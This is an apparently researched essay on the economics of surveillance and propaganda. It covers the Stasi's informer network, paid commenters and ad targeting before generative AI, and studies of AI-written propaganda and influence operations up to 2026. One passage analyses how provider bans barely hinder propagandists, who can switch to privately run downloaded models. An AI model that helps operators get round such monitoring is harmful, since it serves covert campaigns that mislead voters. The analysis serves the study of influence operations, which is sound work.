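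The Stasi also saved labour by being selective. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, employees in postal uniforms sifted all letters at the country's 15 sorting offices but closely examined only certain categories, such as international mail and letters to or from East Berlin. Ordinary people seldom had a telephone, so phone tapping mostly covered international calls and diplomats.

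### A hundred kilometres of paper

The Stasi Records Archive holds 111 kilometres of documents. According to the DDR Museum's *From scraps of paper to mountains of files*, about 51 kilometres come from the Stasi's own archives, and the other 60 lay unsorted in employees' offices in 1990. Jedlitschka's figures imply that about 12 of the 111 kilometres are index cards, some 39 million of them. The central card file covered six million people, including about a million West Germans. Files on individuals range from a few pages to more than a hundred volumes.

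One officer could have read only a tiny fraction of the archive. If a metre of shelf holds 8,000 sheets, the 99 kilometres of paper other than index cards come to about 800 million sheets. An officer who read one sheet a minute, eight hours a day, 220 days a year, would get through about 105,000 sheets a year, or about half of one per cent of the total in a forty-year career. All 13,700 political-operative officers together could have read everything once in about seven months, but only if they did no other work.

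The Stasi could therefore read its archive, but the archive was far too big for any one person to know. An officer who had a person's name could look it up in the card index and send for the file. It was much harder to notice that informers in six towns had reported similar complaints in the same week, unless somebody had decided in advance to collect such reports. The Stasi began introducing computers in the late 1960s, but most of its information remained on paper.

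Jedlitschka maintains that the Stasi's system for storing and distributing information worked extremely well until the end, and he rejects the idea that the Stasi had more information than it could handle. The calculation is compatible with his view, since most police work starts with a particular suspect and requires only a small part of the archive.

### Why fear reached further than the informers

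People change their behaviour when they think someone might be watching, and they usually cannot tell whether anyone is. If one in 87 East Germans was an informer, as the figure of 189,000 implies, and informers were spread randomly across groups, the chance that any one friend was an informer would have been about 1%. The chance of at least one informer would have been 29% among 30 colleagues and 50% among 60 people. Lichter and colleagues count only informers who actively spied, on average 0.38% of a county's population, which lowers the chance among 30 people to 11%.

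These are still high odds for anyone with something to lose. Without a trial or imprisonment, the Stasi could have a critic's child turned away from university or block the critic's promotion. It also regularly made trouble for relatives, and it ruined reputations by spreading false stories that contained some truth. People could not know which meetings had an informer in them, so it was safest to keep quiet at all of them. The historian Richard Popplewell, whom Lichter and colleagues quote, wrote that simply knowing about the Stasi prevented independent discussion "in all but the smallest groups".

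Jedlitschka similarly attributes the Stasi's power to the myth that it was everywhere. That myth depended on people knowing that informers existed and that critics suffered, but not who the informers were.

Fear also makes enforcement cheaper, since the police don't have to punish people who obey, but a system that relies on fear is fragile. If the police can arrest 500 people in an evening and 100 turn up to protest, they can all expect to be arrested. If 50,000 turn up, each person's risk of arrest is 1%. The police can still arrest as many people as before, but the threat of arrest is much weaker, and each person who sees the crowd has less reason to stay at home.

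### What informers did to trust

Measuring the lasting effects of surveillance is difficult because the Stasi chose where to recruit. People in counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more after reunification. Lichter and colleagues suspect that the Stasi recruited more heavily where people were more engaged and the economy had more potential, which would hide the harm.

They got round this by using differences between the Stasi's districts. The leadership in Berlin made nearly all political decisions, but each Stasi district office decided how to secure its own territory. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border therefore had the same laws but different Stasi commanders. The researchers compared people who had lived in such pairs of counties in 1989, using a survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990 and followed them for two decades.

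Even within a pair, the Stasi might have recruited more informers in one county than in the other because of something about its residents. The researchers therefore predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district, and used only the predicted differences. This should remove the effect of local suspicions and leave that of the district's general policy.

Informers made up between 0.12% and 1.03% of a county's population, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in that share lowered trust in strangers by about 0.1 standard deviations and political interest by 0.26. It made people 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote. It also reduced monthly income by €84, about as much as 0.6 fewer years of schooling would, and raised the share of time spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

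Several checks support a causal reading. Within the pairs, informer density had no relation to turnout, unemployment or religion in the 1920s and 1930s. Political arrests did not account for the results. The effect on political interest was present immediately after reunification, before people could read their files, so it did not come from learning who had informed on them. The effects on income and unemployment emerged only by the mid-1990s, which fits the researchers' theory that mistrust harmed the economy. They were smaller among people born after 1973, who had spent less of their lives under surveillance.

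The design has weaknesses, however. Informer density differed by an average of 0.149 percentage points between neighbouring areas on opposite sides of a district border, compared with 0.121 points between neighbouring areas in the same district, so the borders add only modest variation. The study also covers only 14 districts, excluding East Berlin. Another result, that surveillance made people less likely to become self-employed, narrowly missed statistical significance in tests that accounted for the small number of districts.

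The study also compares more surveillance with less, not with none. Everyone in East Germany knew about the Stasi, so the estimates miss any damage that fear did equally everywhere, and the total damage to trust could be larger.

### The cost of watchers

Between 1968 and 1982 the Stasi's staff grew by 123%. Relations with the West were improving in these years, but Gieseke explains that the resulting flow of diplomats, journalists and visitors gave the Stasi more people to watch. In February 1989 the head of the state's economic planning commission asked for the Stasi's total staff and wage costs. The party leadership dismissed the request after Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi since 1957, intervened.

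The Stasi, like other employers, was limited by the supply of labour. In January 1983 Mielke ordered his departments to stop expanding, citing economic difficulties, the smaller generations reaching working age and government cuts to planned funds. Annual staff growth fell from about 4% to less than 2%, but did not stop until 1987. The Stasi also required political loyalty from all its employees, including kitchen staff, which further reduced the number of potential recruits.

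Mielke also warned that a larger staff brought greater security risks. The state had to pay each new watcher, who might also reveal its secrets. Replacing watchers and enforcers with AI could reduce both problems.

### People who can refuse

Anyone who works in a system of coercion can do the job badly or refuse to do it, though it is sometimes hard to tell afterwards who did. Seltzer and Anderson list René Carmille, the head of the French statistical agency during the German occupation, among officials who put vulnerable people at risk by proposing large new collections of data. Other writers credit Carmille, who died in the Dachau concentration camp in 1945, with delaying the work and keeping religion off the punched cards.

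The Stasi had plenty of warning before the revolution of 1989. That summer, thousands of East Germans fled to the West through Hungary. Documents in the Stasi-Mediathek record that in late August Mielke asked one of his generals whether "17 June" was about to break out, meaning the 1953 uprising that Soviet tanks had crushed. In September he wanted informers to name acquaintances who hoped to leave, so that the Stasi could ban them from travelling.

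This was a way to stop people one at a time. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The security forces had prepared to break up the march but let them pass. Jedlitschka blames the ageing party leaders, who reacted too late to the Stasi's reports and gave it no clear goals, so its employees lost direction and motivation.

In November the Stasi's chain of command began to break down. Gieseke describes lower ranks turning on the generals over privileges such as Western cars and a private shop. On 21 November Wolfgang Schwanitz, Mielke's successor, complained that staff were looking for other jobs and warned against "anarchy". On the night of 4 December soldiers in the Stasi's guard regiment protested that they had served "in the name of criminals" and prepared to march to the motorway with candles and block traffic. By 7 December the leadership rated the regiment's fighting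 value at zero. Meanwhile citizens were occupying Stasi offices and stopping employees from destroying the files.

Most of these refusals came after the Wall had opened and the party had begun to give way, so they were probably as much a result of the collapse as a cause. Restraint by those in command may have mattered more, since nobody in Berlin ordered the forces in Leipzig to shoot and this time the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. But once employees stopped expecting the regime to survive, the Stasi's size could not save it. The Stasi had taken almost forty years to build a staff of 91,015, and more than a third of them had lost their jobs by 24 January 1990.

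## Online advertising, paid commenters and bots before generative AI

Between about 2008 and 2020, social media platforms such as Facebook and Twitter made it cheap to distribute messages. A campaign could reach millions of people, and choose which ones, without a place in the cable line-up or 75,000 volunteers. But it still needed people to write the messages and answer replies.

### How an advertiser buys exposure

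An advertiser on Facebook starts by describing an audience. It can choose ages, places and interests, upload a list of names for Facebook to match with accounts, or ask for users who resemble the people on the list. It then supplies one or more versions of the advertisement, sets a budget and picks a goal, such as views or clicks. When a user opens the site, Facebook automatically holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The result depends on how much each is willing to pay and how likely Facebook estimates the user is to watch or click. Within hours the advertiser can see which version is doing best and move its money there.

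Advertisers can use interests as a proxy for a characteristic, such as race, without naming it. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, describe a Facebook advertisement that urged Black Americans to boycott the 2016 election. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran accounts posing as Americans, bought the advertisement and targeted it at users interested in topics including Malcolm X, Martin Luther King Jr. and African American history.

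For a 2018 experiment in Florida, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), in *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?*, worked with a Democratic-leaning political committee that spent $60,000 on two videos about gun control. The videos received about 1.13 million views of at least three seconds, the point at which people could skip them, and 118,000 views to the end. That works out to about 5 cents per view of at least three seconds, or 51 cents per full view.

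The researchers picked 106 of 210 postal areas at random to receive the videos. After adjusting for earlier elections, they estimated that the videos lowered the Democratic share of the vote by 0.04 percentage points, with a margin of error running from a 1.7-point loss to a 1.6-point gain. Combining this result with three earlier experiments on online advertising gave a best estimate of a 0.7-point gain. These figures include people who never noticed the advertisements, so the effect on an actual viewer could be larger.

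### Fifty-nine experiments on campaign advertisements

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) measured how political advertisements affect people who watch them, by repeating one survey experiment in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Each time, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. Some watched one or two of the campaign's current advertisements, while a control group watched a car insurance advertisement, and everyone answered a short survey afterward. This produced 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, with 34,000 participants.

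On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and the effects varied little by who paid for the advertisement, the viewer's party or whether the viewer lived in a closely contested state. Researchers later tested AI directly against advertisements of this kind.

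The data don't quite support the conclusion that effects are small everywhere. The estimated standard deviation between experiments was 2 points for voting intentions, so an advertisement one standard deviation better than average would move them by 2.7 points, almost four times the average. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) examined 617 advertisements that 51 American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. They found small but meaningful differences between advertisements, and the usual theories of persuasion did little to predict those differences. A campaign that wanted the best advertisement therefore had to produce several and test them.

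The 59 experiments also measured only the immediate effect of seeing one more advertisement, in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. If the effects of many advertisements added up and lasted, they could decide a close election. However, the evidence suggests that they don't last. In a field experiment with Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas, television advertising raised his support by about 5 points, but the effect disappeared within a week.

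### Forty-nine field experiments on campaign contact

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) collects 40 studies of letters, phone calls, home visits and advertisements from real campaigns. In the last two months before a general election, contact changed the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the most optimistic reading of the data, the effect was one voter in 175.

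Few of these studies measured the effect of personal conversations precisely, so Kalla and Broockman added nine of their own with Working America, an organization that sends canvassers to people's homes. They recruited voters for an apparently unrelated series of online surveys. Canvassers then visited these voters and discussed either the candidates or a neutral topic. Only people who answered the door received the follow-up survey, so the researchers could compare voters who had all had a conversation. With these studies included, the average effect of personal contact near a general election was 0.58 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

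Contacting voters early in a campaign often seemed to work, but the effect did not last. In late August 2016, canvassers in Ohio raised support for the Democratic candidate for the Senate. That effect had vanished by election day, and the same approach closer to the election had no effect even immediately afterwards. Kalla and Broockman suggest that by then voters have heard the arguments they care about and fall back on party loyalty. Results from votes without party labels support this. Contact moved the vote by an average of 3.2 points in referendums, and Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia.

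A campaign can also do better by running experiments first and then concentrating on the groups that responded. According to Kalla and Broockman, in one state this won Working America 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than conventional targeting. The method requires large trials early in the campaign, though, and the evidence that it works comes from a non-randomized comparison.

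### Ten minutes on the doorstep

Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, found that one kind of canvassing had lasting effects. Volunteers and staff from two gay and transgender rights organizations visited voters in Miami. The county had just banned discrimination against transgender people, and the organizations feared a backlash. In conversations of about ten minutes, the canvassers asked people for their views without arguing, then invited them to describe a time when others had judged them for being different and to consider whether transgender people's experience was similar. This approach became known as deep canvassing.

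The researchers wrote to 68,378 registered voters, and 1,825 completed a first survey. They assigned half to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling. Across the two groups, 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters. The conversations about transgender people warmed voters' feelings towards them by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the groups remained three months later.

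The effect on support for the law was less clear. Support did not differ between the two groups after three days or three weeks. The researchers suspected that many people did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question from the sixth week. Support was then 0.36 points higher in the treatment group on a scale from −3 to +3. Participants next watched an advertisement attacking such laws, which lowered support in both groups. The advertisement's effect had worn off by three months, and the treatment group was still 0.30 points more supportive. This last difference was only just statistically significant in a one-sided test.

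In 2015 the journal *Science* retracted a similar study of canvassing by one of the same organizations, so repeating the result was important. The follow-up, *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), covered 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. Arguments alone did not change attitudes to unauthorized immigrants. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging them, attitudes improved by only about 0.08 standard deviations, but the effect lasted at least four months.

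Deep canvassing takes a lot of labour, partly because most people don't come to the door. In Miami the canvassers reached 27% of the voters on their lists, or about nine voters per canvasser. If a canvasser has three conversations an hour and earns $20 an hour, talking to a million voters would take 170 people working full-time for a year and cost $6.7 million in wages, before training and travel. Each conversation would cost about as much as 125 three-second views of the Florida videos.

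### What Cambridge Analytica claimed

While these studies were finding small effects, many people came to believe that online advertising could swing elections almost at will. Much of that belief came from Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then for Donald Trump's. In 2014 the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan paid people to take a personality test through a Facebook app. About 270,000 installed it, but the app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that Kogan had given the consultancy data from up to 87 million users. Alexander Nix, its chief executive, boasted in 2016 that it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. When newspapers revealed the source of the data in March 2018, many commentators concluded that the company had won Trump the election.

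For that to be true, the company had to infer people's personalities, write advertisements that suited them and change votes as a result. The evidence gets weaker at each step. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that the pages people "like" on Facebook help predict their personality. The predictions had correlations of between 0.29 and 0.43 with personality test scores, so they explained less than a fifth of the variation in those scores.

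Most of the evidence that matching advertisements to personality works comes from product marketing. In a 2017 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, women were about 50% more likely to buy cosmetics after seeing an advertisement that suited their level of extraversion than after seeing one that did not. The advertisements reached about 3.1 million people but led to only 390 purchases. Critics also pointed out that Facebook's software, rather than random assignment, decided which users saw which version, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

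No published experiment shows that Cambridge Analytica changed votes. Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital campaign, credited Facebook advertisements with the victory, but said he had not used Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles because he doubted they worked. Britain's data protection regulator, which seized the company's records, reported in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly standard and that some of its staff had doubted its claims.

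Coppock, Hill and Vavreck did not measure personality, so their experiments cannot rule out that targeting by personality works. Kim and colleagues cite research in which targeting people by issue made messages 70% more persuasive. If personality targeting did as well, it would raise the average effect in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments from 0.7 points to 1.2 points, which could matter in a close election but is far from mind control. Researchers later returned to the question using personalized messages written by AI. The scandal proved that a company could obtain data on tens of millions of people without their knowledge, a serious abuse whether or not the data helped to persuade anyone.

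### Paid commenters and bots

People often judge what others think by the comments and number of likes on a post. Paid commenters exploit this by posing as ordinary people. They open accounts with invented names and other people's photographs, post about everyday matters for a while to look genuine, and then join political discussions.

Marat Burkhard, a former employee of the Internet Research Agency, told Radio Free Europe in 2015 that he had worked in a team of three that posted on local Russian forums. One of them would criticize the authorities, and the other two would disagree with him, one adding a picture and the other a link. To readers, it looked like a debate that the government's side was winning. Each employee had to write 135 comments in a twelve-hour shift, about one every five minutes.

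Before generative AI, bots (accounts controlled by software) could seldom hold a convincing conversation, so operators mainly used them to amplify what people had written. One operator could have hundreds of accounts repost or like the same message within minutes. The platform's software might then treat the message as popular and show it to real users. Copied text and simultaneous posting made bots easier to detect than people who wrote every comment afresh, but those people were much slower.

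The largest known operation of this kind relied on people, the Chinese government commenters known as the "50-cent party" after a rumour that they earn half a yuan, about 8 US cents, for each post. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, studied a leaked archive of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. Commenters had emailed copies of their posts to the office to prove they had done their work. The researchers extracted 43,757 posts from 2013 and 2014, and estimated from them that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationwide.

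Almost all of the posts came from government offices, whose employees seem to have written them as part of their ordinary duties, contrary to the rumour about payment. At Burkhard's pace, about 15,000 people working 220 shifts a year could write 448 million posts. That is far fewer than the 500,000 to 2 million commenters journalists had suggested, although many part-time writers may well share the work.

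About 80% of the posts in the leaked archive were patriotic cheerleading, and hardly any were arguments. Journalists, academics and Chinese internet users had assumed that the commenters argued with the government's critics. When King and colleagues looked at posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50-cent party, they found that 65% were arguments or taunts about foreign countries and just 5% were cheerleading. Many of the leaked posts came in coordinated bursts, for example after deadly riots in Xinjiang in 2013. The researchers infer that the government wants to distract people when a discussion might lead to protests, since arguing with critics would keep people talking about the subject.

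The national total depends on how typical Zhanggong was. The evidence that the commenters aimed to distract readers comes from the content and timing of their posts, and nobody measured whether readers were distracted. But cheerleading has a practical advantage, since a tax official can write it quickly without being good at debate.

### Who saw the Russian accounts in 2016

Facebook said that, over two years, 126 million of its users might have seen content from the Internet Research Agency's campaign in the United States. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, estimate that 32 million American Twitter users could have seen at least one of the agency's posts in the eight months before the 2016 election.

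This figure comes from surveys of 1,496 Twitter users, combined with the posts in those users' feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the final month, the average feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organizations. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway.

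Eady and colleagues checked whether people with more exposure had changed their minds since April. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and views on eight issues, how far apart people thought the candidates were, or voting. The estimated effect was a loss of 0.18 points for Trump, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so a gain of 0.78 points among them would come to about 0.16 points in the whole electorate, compared with Trump's winning margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin.

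The study was observational, and it counted posts that appeared in a user's feed whether or not the user read them. It did not cover Facebook, where the agency bought advertisements, or the Russian hacking of Democratic Party emails, which received heavy news coverage.

Kim and colleagues argue that studies like this miss the effect of advertisements aimed at narrow groups. Their app recorded the Facebook advertisements that about 13,500 people saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, and the researchers then looked up who had voted. Turnout was 1.9 points lower among people who had seen advertisements discouraging voting than among otherwise similar people who had not. Many undisclosed groups, including the Russian agency, ran these advertisements and mostly targeted non-white voters in contested states.

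This is the best evidence that covert online advertising affected behaviour in 2016, but it is weak. When the researchers split the comparison group into people who had seen other political advertisements and people who had seen none, the difference in turnout was not statistically significant for either subgroup. Advertisers had also chosen their targets, perhaps for reasons related to turnout that the statistical adjustments missed. Kim and colleagues equate the effect with 4.7 million lost votes, but they could reach that figure only by applying the 1.9 points to all of the country's roughly 250 million adults, including those who never saw such an advertisement.

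### Writers, languages and attention

Even a well-funded state struggled to find people who could pass as foreigners. According to the US indictment of February 2018, the Internet Research Agency had more than 80 employees on its American project by July 2016, and the wider operation, which also covered Russia and other countries, had a monthly budget of over $1.25 million. The employees on the American project had to write fluent English and know American arguments about race, guns and religion well enough to join in, so commenters who wrote for Russian forums could not simply switch to American ones.

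Four years later, people linked to the agency tried to solve this problem by hiring native speakers. They set up Peace Data, a fake left-wing news site with invented editors, and recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for. The articles were more convincing, but the operators had to find, pay and deceive each writer.

Attracting readers was even harder. On Twitter, 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in the feeds that Eady and colleagues examined, so most of the accounts posing as Americans had almost no audience. The successful accounts depended on real users, whose reposts produced at least three-quarters of the exposure by election day. Peace Data never attracted many such users. Its pages had about 14,000 followers when Facebook removed them in September 2020.

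## Machine-written propaganda, from the forecasts of 2019 to its use in 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of fluent English. If such programs improved, operations like the Internet Research Agency might no longer need to find writers who could pass as Americans.

### What the forecasters expected

OpenAI first published only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam. Some researchers dismissed these fears as hype, since the model often contradicted itself or strayed from the subject. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger versions one at a time while it looked for misuse. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the output's credibility on a ten-point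 scale. The second-smallest version scored 6.07, a version twice as large scored 6.72, and the full model, twice as large again, scored 6.91. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues published a more detailed forecast, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They expected the low cost of generated text to attract new propagandists, especially firms that run campaigns for paying clients. They thought existing propagandists would produce more and might eventually hold individual conversations with their targets. They also expected foreign operators to make fewer language mistakes and to be harder to catch, because each fake account could post different words instead of copying the same text.

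Nearly all of these predictions concern production, and not how many people would read the text or believe it.

### What a machine's drafts save

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much a propagandist could save on writing short social media posts. The cost of a post written by a person is the hourly wage divided by the number of posts that person writes in an hour. From job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Marat Burkhard's quota of 135 comments in twelve hours, or about 11 an hour, falls within that output range. Across thousands of random combinations of wage and output, the average cost was 44 cents a post, with a possible range from 6 cents to $1.91.

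Generating a post with a language model cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents in 2023, so an operator who published everything the model wrote would save nearly the whole cost. But models also produced posts that were absurd or missed the point. In Musser's main scenario, therefore, a person asks for drafts, reads them and publishes the good ones. Each published post then costs

c = (w/(αL) + IC) × 1/p

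Here IC is the cost of running the model for one draft, α is how many times faster a person can obtain and review a draft than write a post, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. Nobody had measured α for propagandists, so Musser let it vary from 2 to 10, roughly the range in studies of programmers who used AI suggestions.

If a post costs 44 cents to write by hand, reviewing a draft is five times as fast as writing one, and running the model costs 1 cent per draft, each reviewed draft costs 9.8 cents. When three-quarters of the drafts are usable, a published post costs about 13 cents, and a campaign of 10 million posts costs $1.3 million instead of $4.4 million. When only a fifth are usable, a post costs 49 cents, which is more than writing it by hand. Across all the combinations of assumptions he tested, Musser found that a model starts to save money, on average, when a quarter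 of its drafts are usable. At three-quarters, it cuts the cost of writing by more than 67%, which saves more than $3 million on 10 million posts. Judging by accounts that Twitter had exposed, operators linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each published more than 10 million posts by the end of 2021.

If a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer, each post still costs a fifth as much to review as to write, however good the drafts are. The operator can save more than that only by publishing without checking. Musser suggests this could work for a campaign meant only to distract people, such as the Chinese government's. The 448 million posts a year that King and colleagues estimated for that campaign would cost $197 million at 44 cents each and $4.5 million at 1 cent each. The comparison is rough because the higher figure assumes Russian wages.

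A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for propagandists among its customers and ban them. Musser assumed that a banned operator needs half an hour to two hours of work to get a new account, at an average cost of $6.84. On that assumption, bans matter little if the company detects fewer than one draft in 1,000, and they cancel the saving from using the model only once it detects somewhere between one in 100 and one in ten. Bans matter even less if the operator can download another model and run it privately. If that model is 90% as good, even the best monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

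Musser deliberately modelled only the writing, so his model leaves out both the fake accounts that spread the content and the people who read it. He notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content, so a two-thirds saving on writing might be a small part of an operation's budget.

### How persuasive single messages are

Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested AI-written articles on readers in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles from covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. For each, they gave GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, a sentence or two containing the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote new versions. The researchers asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the articles' claims, such as the claim that most American drone strikes in the Middle East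 had targeted civilians.

Of the people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. These figures give persuasion rates of about 30% for the original and 25% for GPT-3. The gap largely disappeared when a person improved the instructions or discarded articles that missed the point, the same division of labour as in Musser's main scenario. The rates are higher than those for most partisan news, but persuasion was also easier in this experiment. The researchers had recruited participants to read the whole article, and participants answered immediately afterwards about claims most of them had probably never considered.

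Larger models turned out to be little more persuasive than smaller ones. For *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American political issues, and showed them to 25,982 people. The most advanced models of the time were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the difference came from whether a message was coherent and stayed on topic, and size made almost no difference among models that could write such messages.

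This further weakens the case for monitoring. If a small model that anyone can download writes nearly as persuasively as the best commercial one, a propagandist banned from the commercial model loses little by switching. But the finding applies only to single messages. A more capable model has more opportunity to use its abilities in a conversation, and later experiments found larger effects there.

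Language models also made it easy to write a different message for every reader, as Cambridge Analytica claimed to do. Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested this in 2024 with 8,587 people, using GPT-4 to tailor political messages to their personal characteristics. The tailored messages persuaded people, but no more than untailored ones. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported the same year that ChatGPT messages influenced people more when matched to their personality. However, much of their evidence was participants' own ratings of how persuasive a message was, which is weaker than a measured change of opinion.

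### A Russian site before and after AI

For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues had a rare chance to study a propaganda outlet as it adopted AI. The outlet, DC Weekly, posed as a Washington news site but belonged to a network with ties to Russia. It mostly copied articles from other outlets until September 2023, when its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a political slant. They sometimes left traces of their instructions to the model in the published text, which helped the researchers date the change.

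The site's daily output more than doubled, and its articles covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed articles from before and after the change to 880 Americans, who found them about equally persuasive, as Goldstein's experiment would suggest. But the study compared only one site over time, and the operators might have expanded it anyway.

The survey also doesn't show how many people read DC Weekly. The site's best-known story falsely claimed that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million. It spread widely in late 2023 because influential Americans, including politicians, repeated it. The site's thousands of routine articles probably helped mainly by making it look like a real newspaper.

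### The elections of 2024

Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes one prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In a large survey of AI researchers, 79% were significantly or extremely concerned that AI would help people manipulate public opinion on a large scale.

In January 2024 a political consultant arranged for thousands of voters in New Hampshire to receive phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The audio reportedly cost about a dollar to make. But people who looked for deception like this found few cases. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 viral examples of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Meta, which owns Facebook, said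 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated.

Simon and Altay conclude that AI mattered far less than politicians' willingness to lie and break norms, and they give five reasons. Persuading large numbers of people is hard with any tool. Campaigns struggle to reach their targets because people have so much else to read and watch. Campaigns also made limited use of AI to target individuals, and the evidence that such targeting works is weak. Votes depend heavily on party loyalty, social background and personal circumstances. People also choose whom to trust, and a message from a stranger has little influence on them, even if AI has written it well.

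The first reason has the most evidence. Besides the field experiments on campaign contact, Simon and Altay cite an eight-month social media advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable American voters, which had only small effects on turnout. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, knowledge or opinions of the candidates. Simon had already made the sceptical argument in 2023, before most of the elections.

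A few months before Simon and Altay's review appeared, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) objected to verdicts of this kind in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, arguing that nobody had enough data to judge. They tried to build an archive of AI use in American political communication and found 71 examples. Three other trackers found fewer than 100 each, and a Purdue University team using a much broader definition found just under 500, going back to 2017. Brennen and colleagues blame poor access for much of the shortage. Meta and Google label some political advertisements as digitally created but omit the label from their downloadable data, so research assistants had to scroll through advertisements looking for a line of small grey text. Social media companies had also restricted researchers' access to posts, and political consultants submitted very few examples,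 perhaps because voters dislike AI.

This objection is convincing about volume, especially for text, since a competent AI-written post carries no label and looks like any other. It is weaker about effects, because a message that researchers fail to detect still has to reach voters and overcome their party loyalties. Brennen and colleagues themselves accept that the worst predictions did not come true. Simon and Altay's reasons rest largely on studies of advertisements and other one-way messages, so they provide less guidance about a program that replies.

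### What the developers caught

The companies that run the models have the best view of how propagandists use them. They can read the instructions an operator types, often before anything appears online. They rate the material on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far it spread but not whether it changed opinions. Ben Nimmo, later an investigator at OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020. Category One means that the material stayed within one community on one platform. Higher categories cover spread to other platforms, then to mainstream media (Four), to celebrities and other prominent people (Five), and to a policy response or violence (Six).

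Most operations before autumn 2026 had low ratings. In a follow-up on "Stop News", an operation that posted in several languages, OpenAI (2025) found that an associated African news brand had 172 followers on X. The brand's 50 YouTube videos, which used an AI newsreader, had about 255,000 views, but there was no sign that anyone had cited or reshared them. A Chinese operation posted large numbers of comments on several platforms, but OpenAI found that often the only replies came from the operation's own accounts. In 2026 Chinese operators tried to stir up opposition to American data centres, and OpenAI judged that this effort did not spread meaningfully either. A Russian-run institute did somewhat better. Its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

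Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them illustrate how loosely volume and reach are connected.

| Operation | What it produced | Audience Anthropic found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | None outside its own network | One |
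| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little visible engagement | Two |
| Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No sign of spread to real communities | Two |
| One operator in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several channels, but no wider audience | Three |
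| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | Radio listeners and readers of local news | Four |

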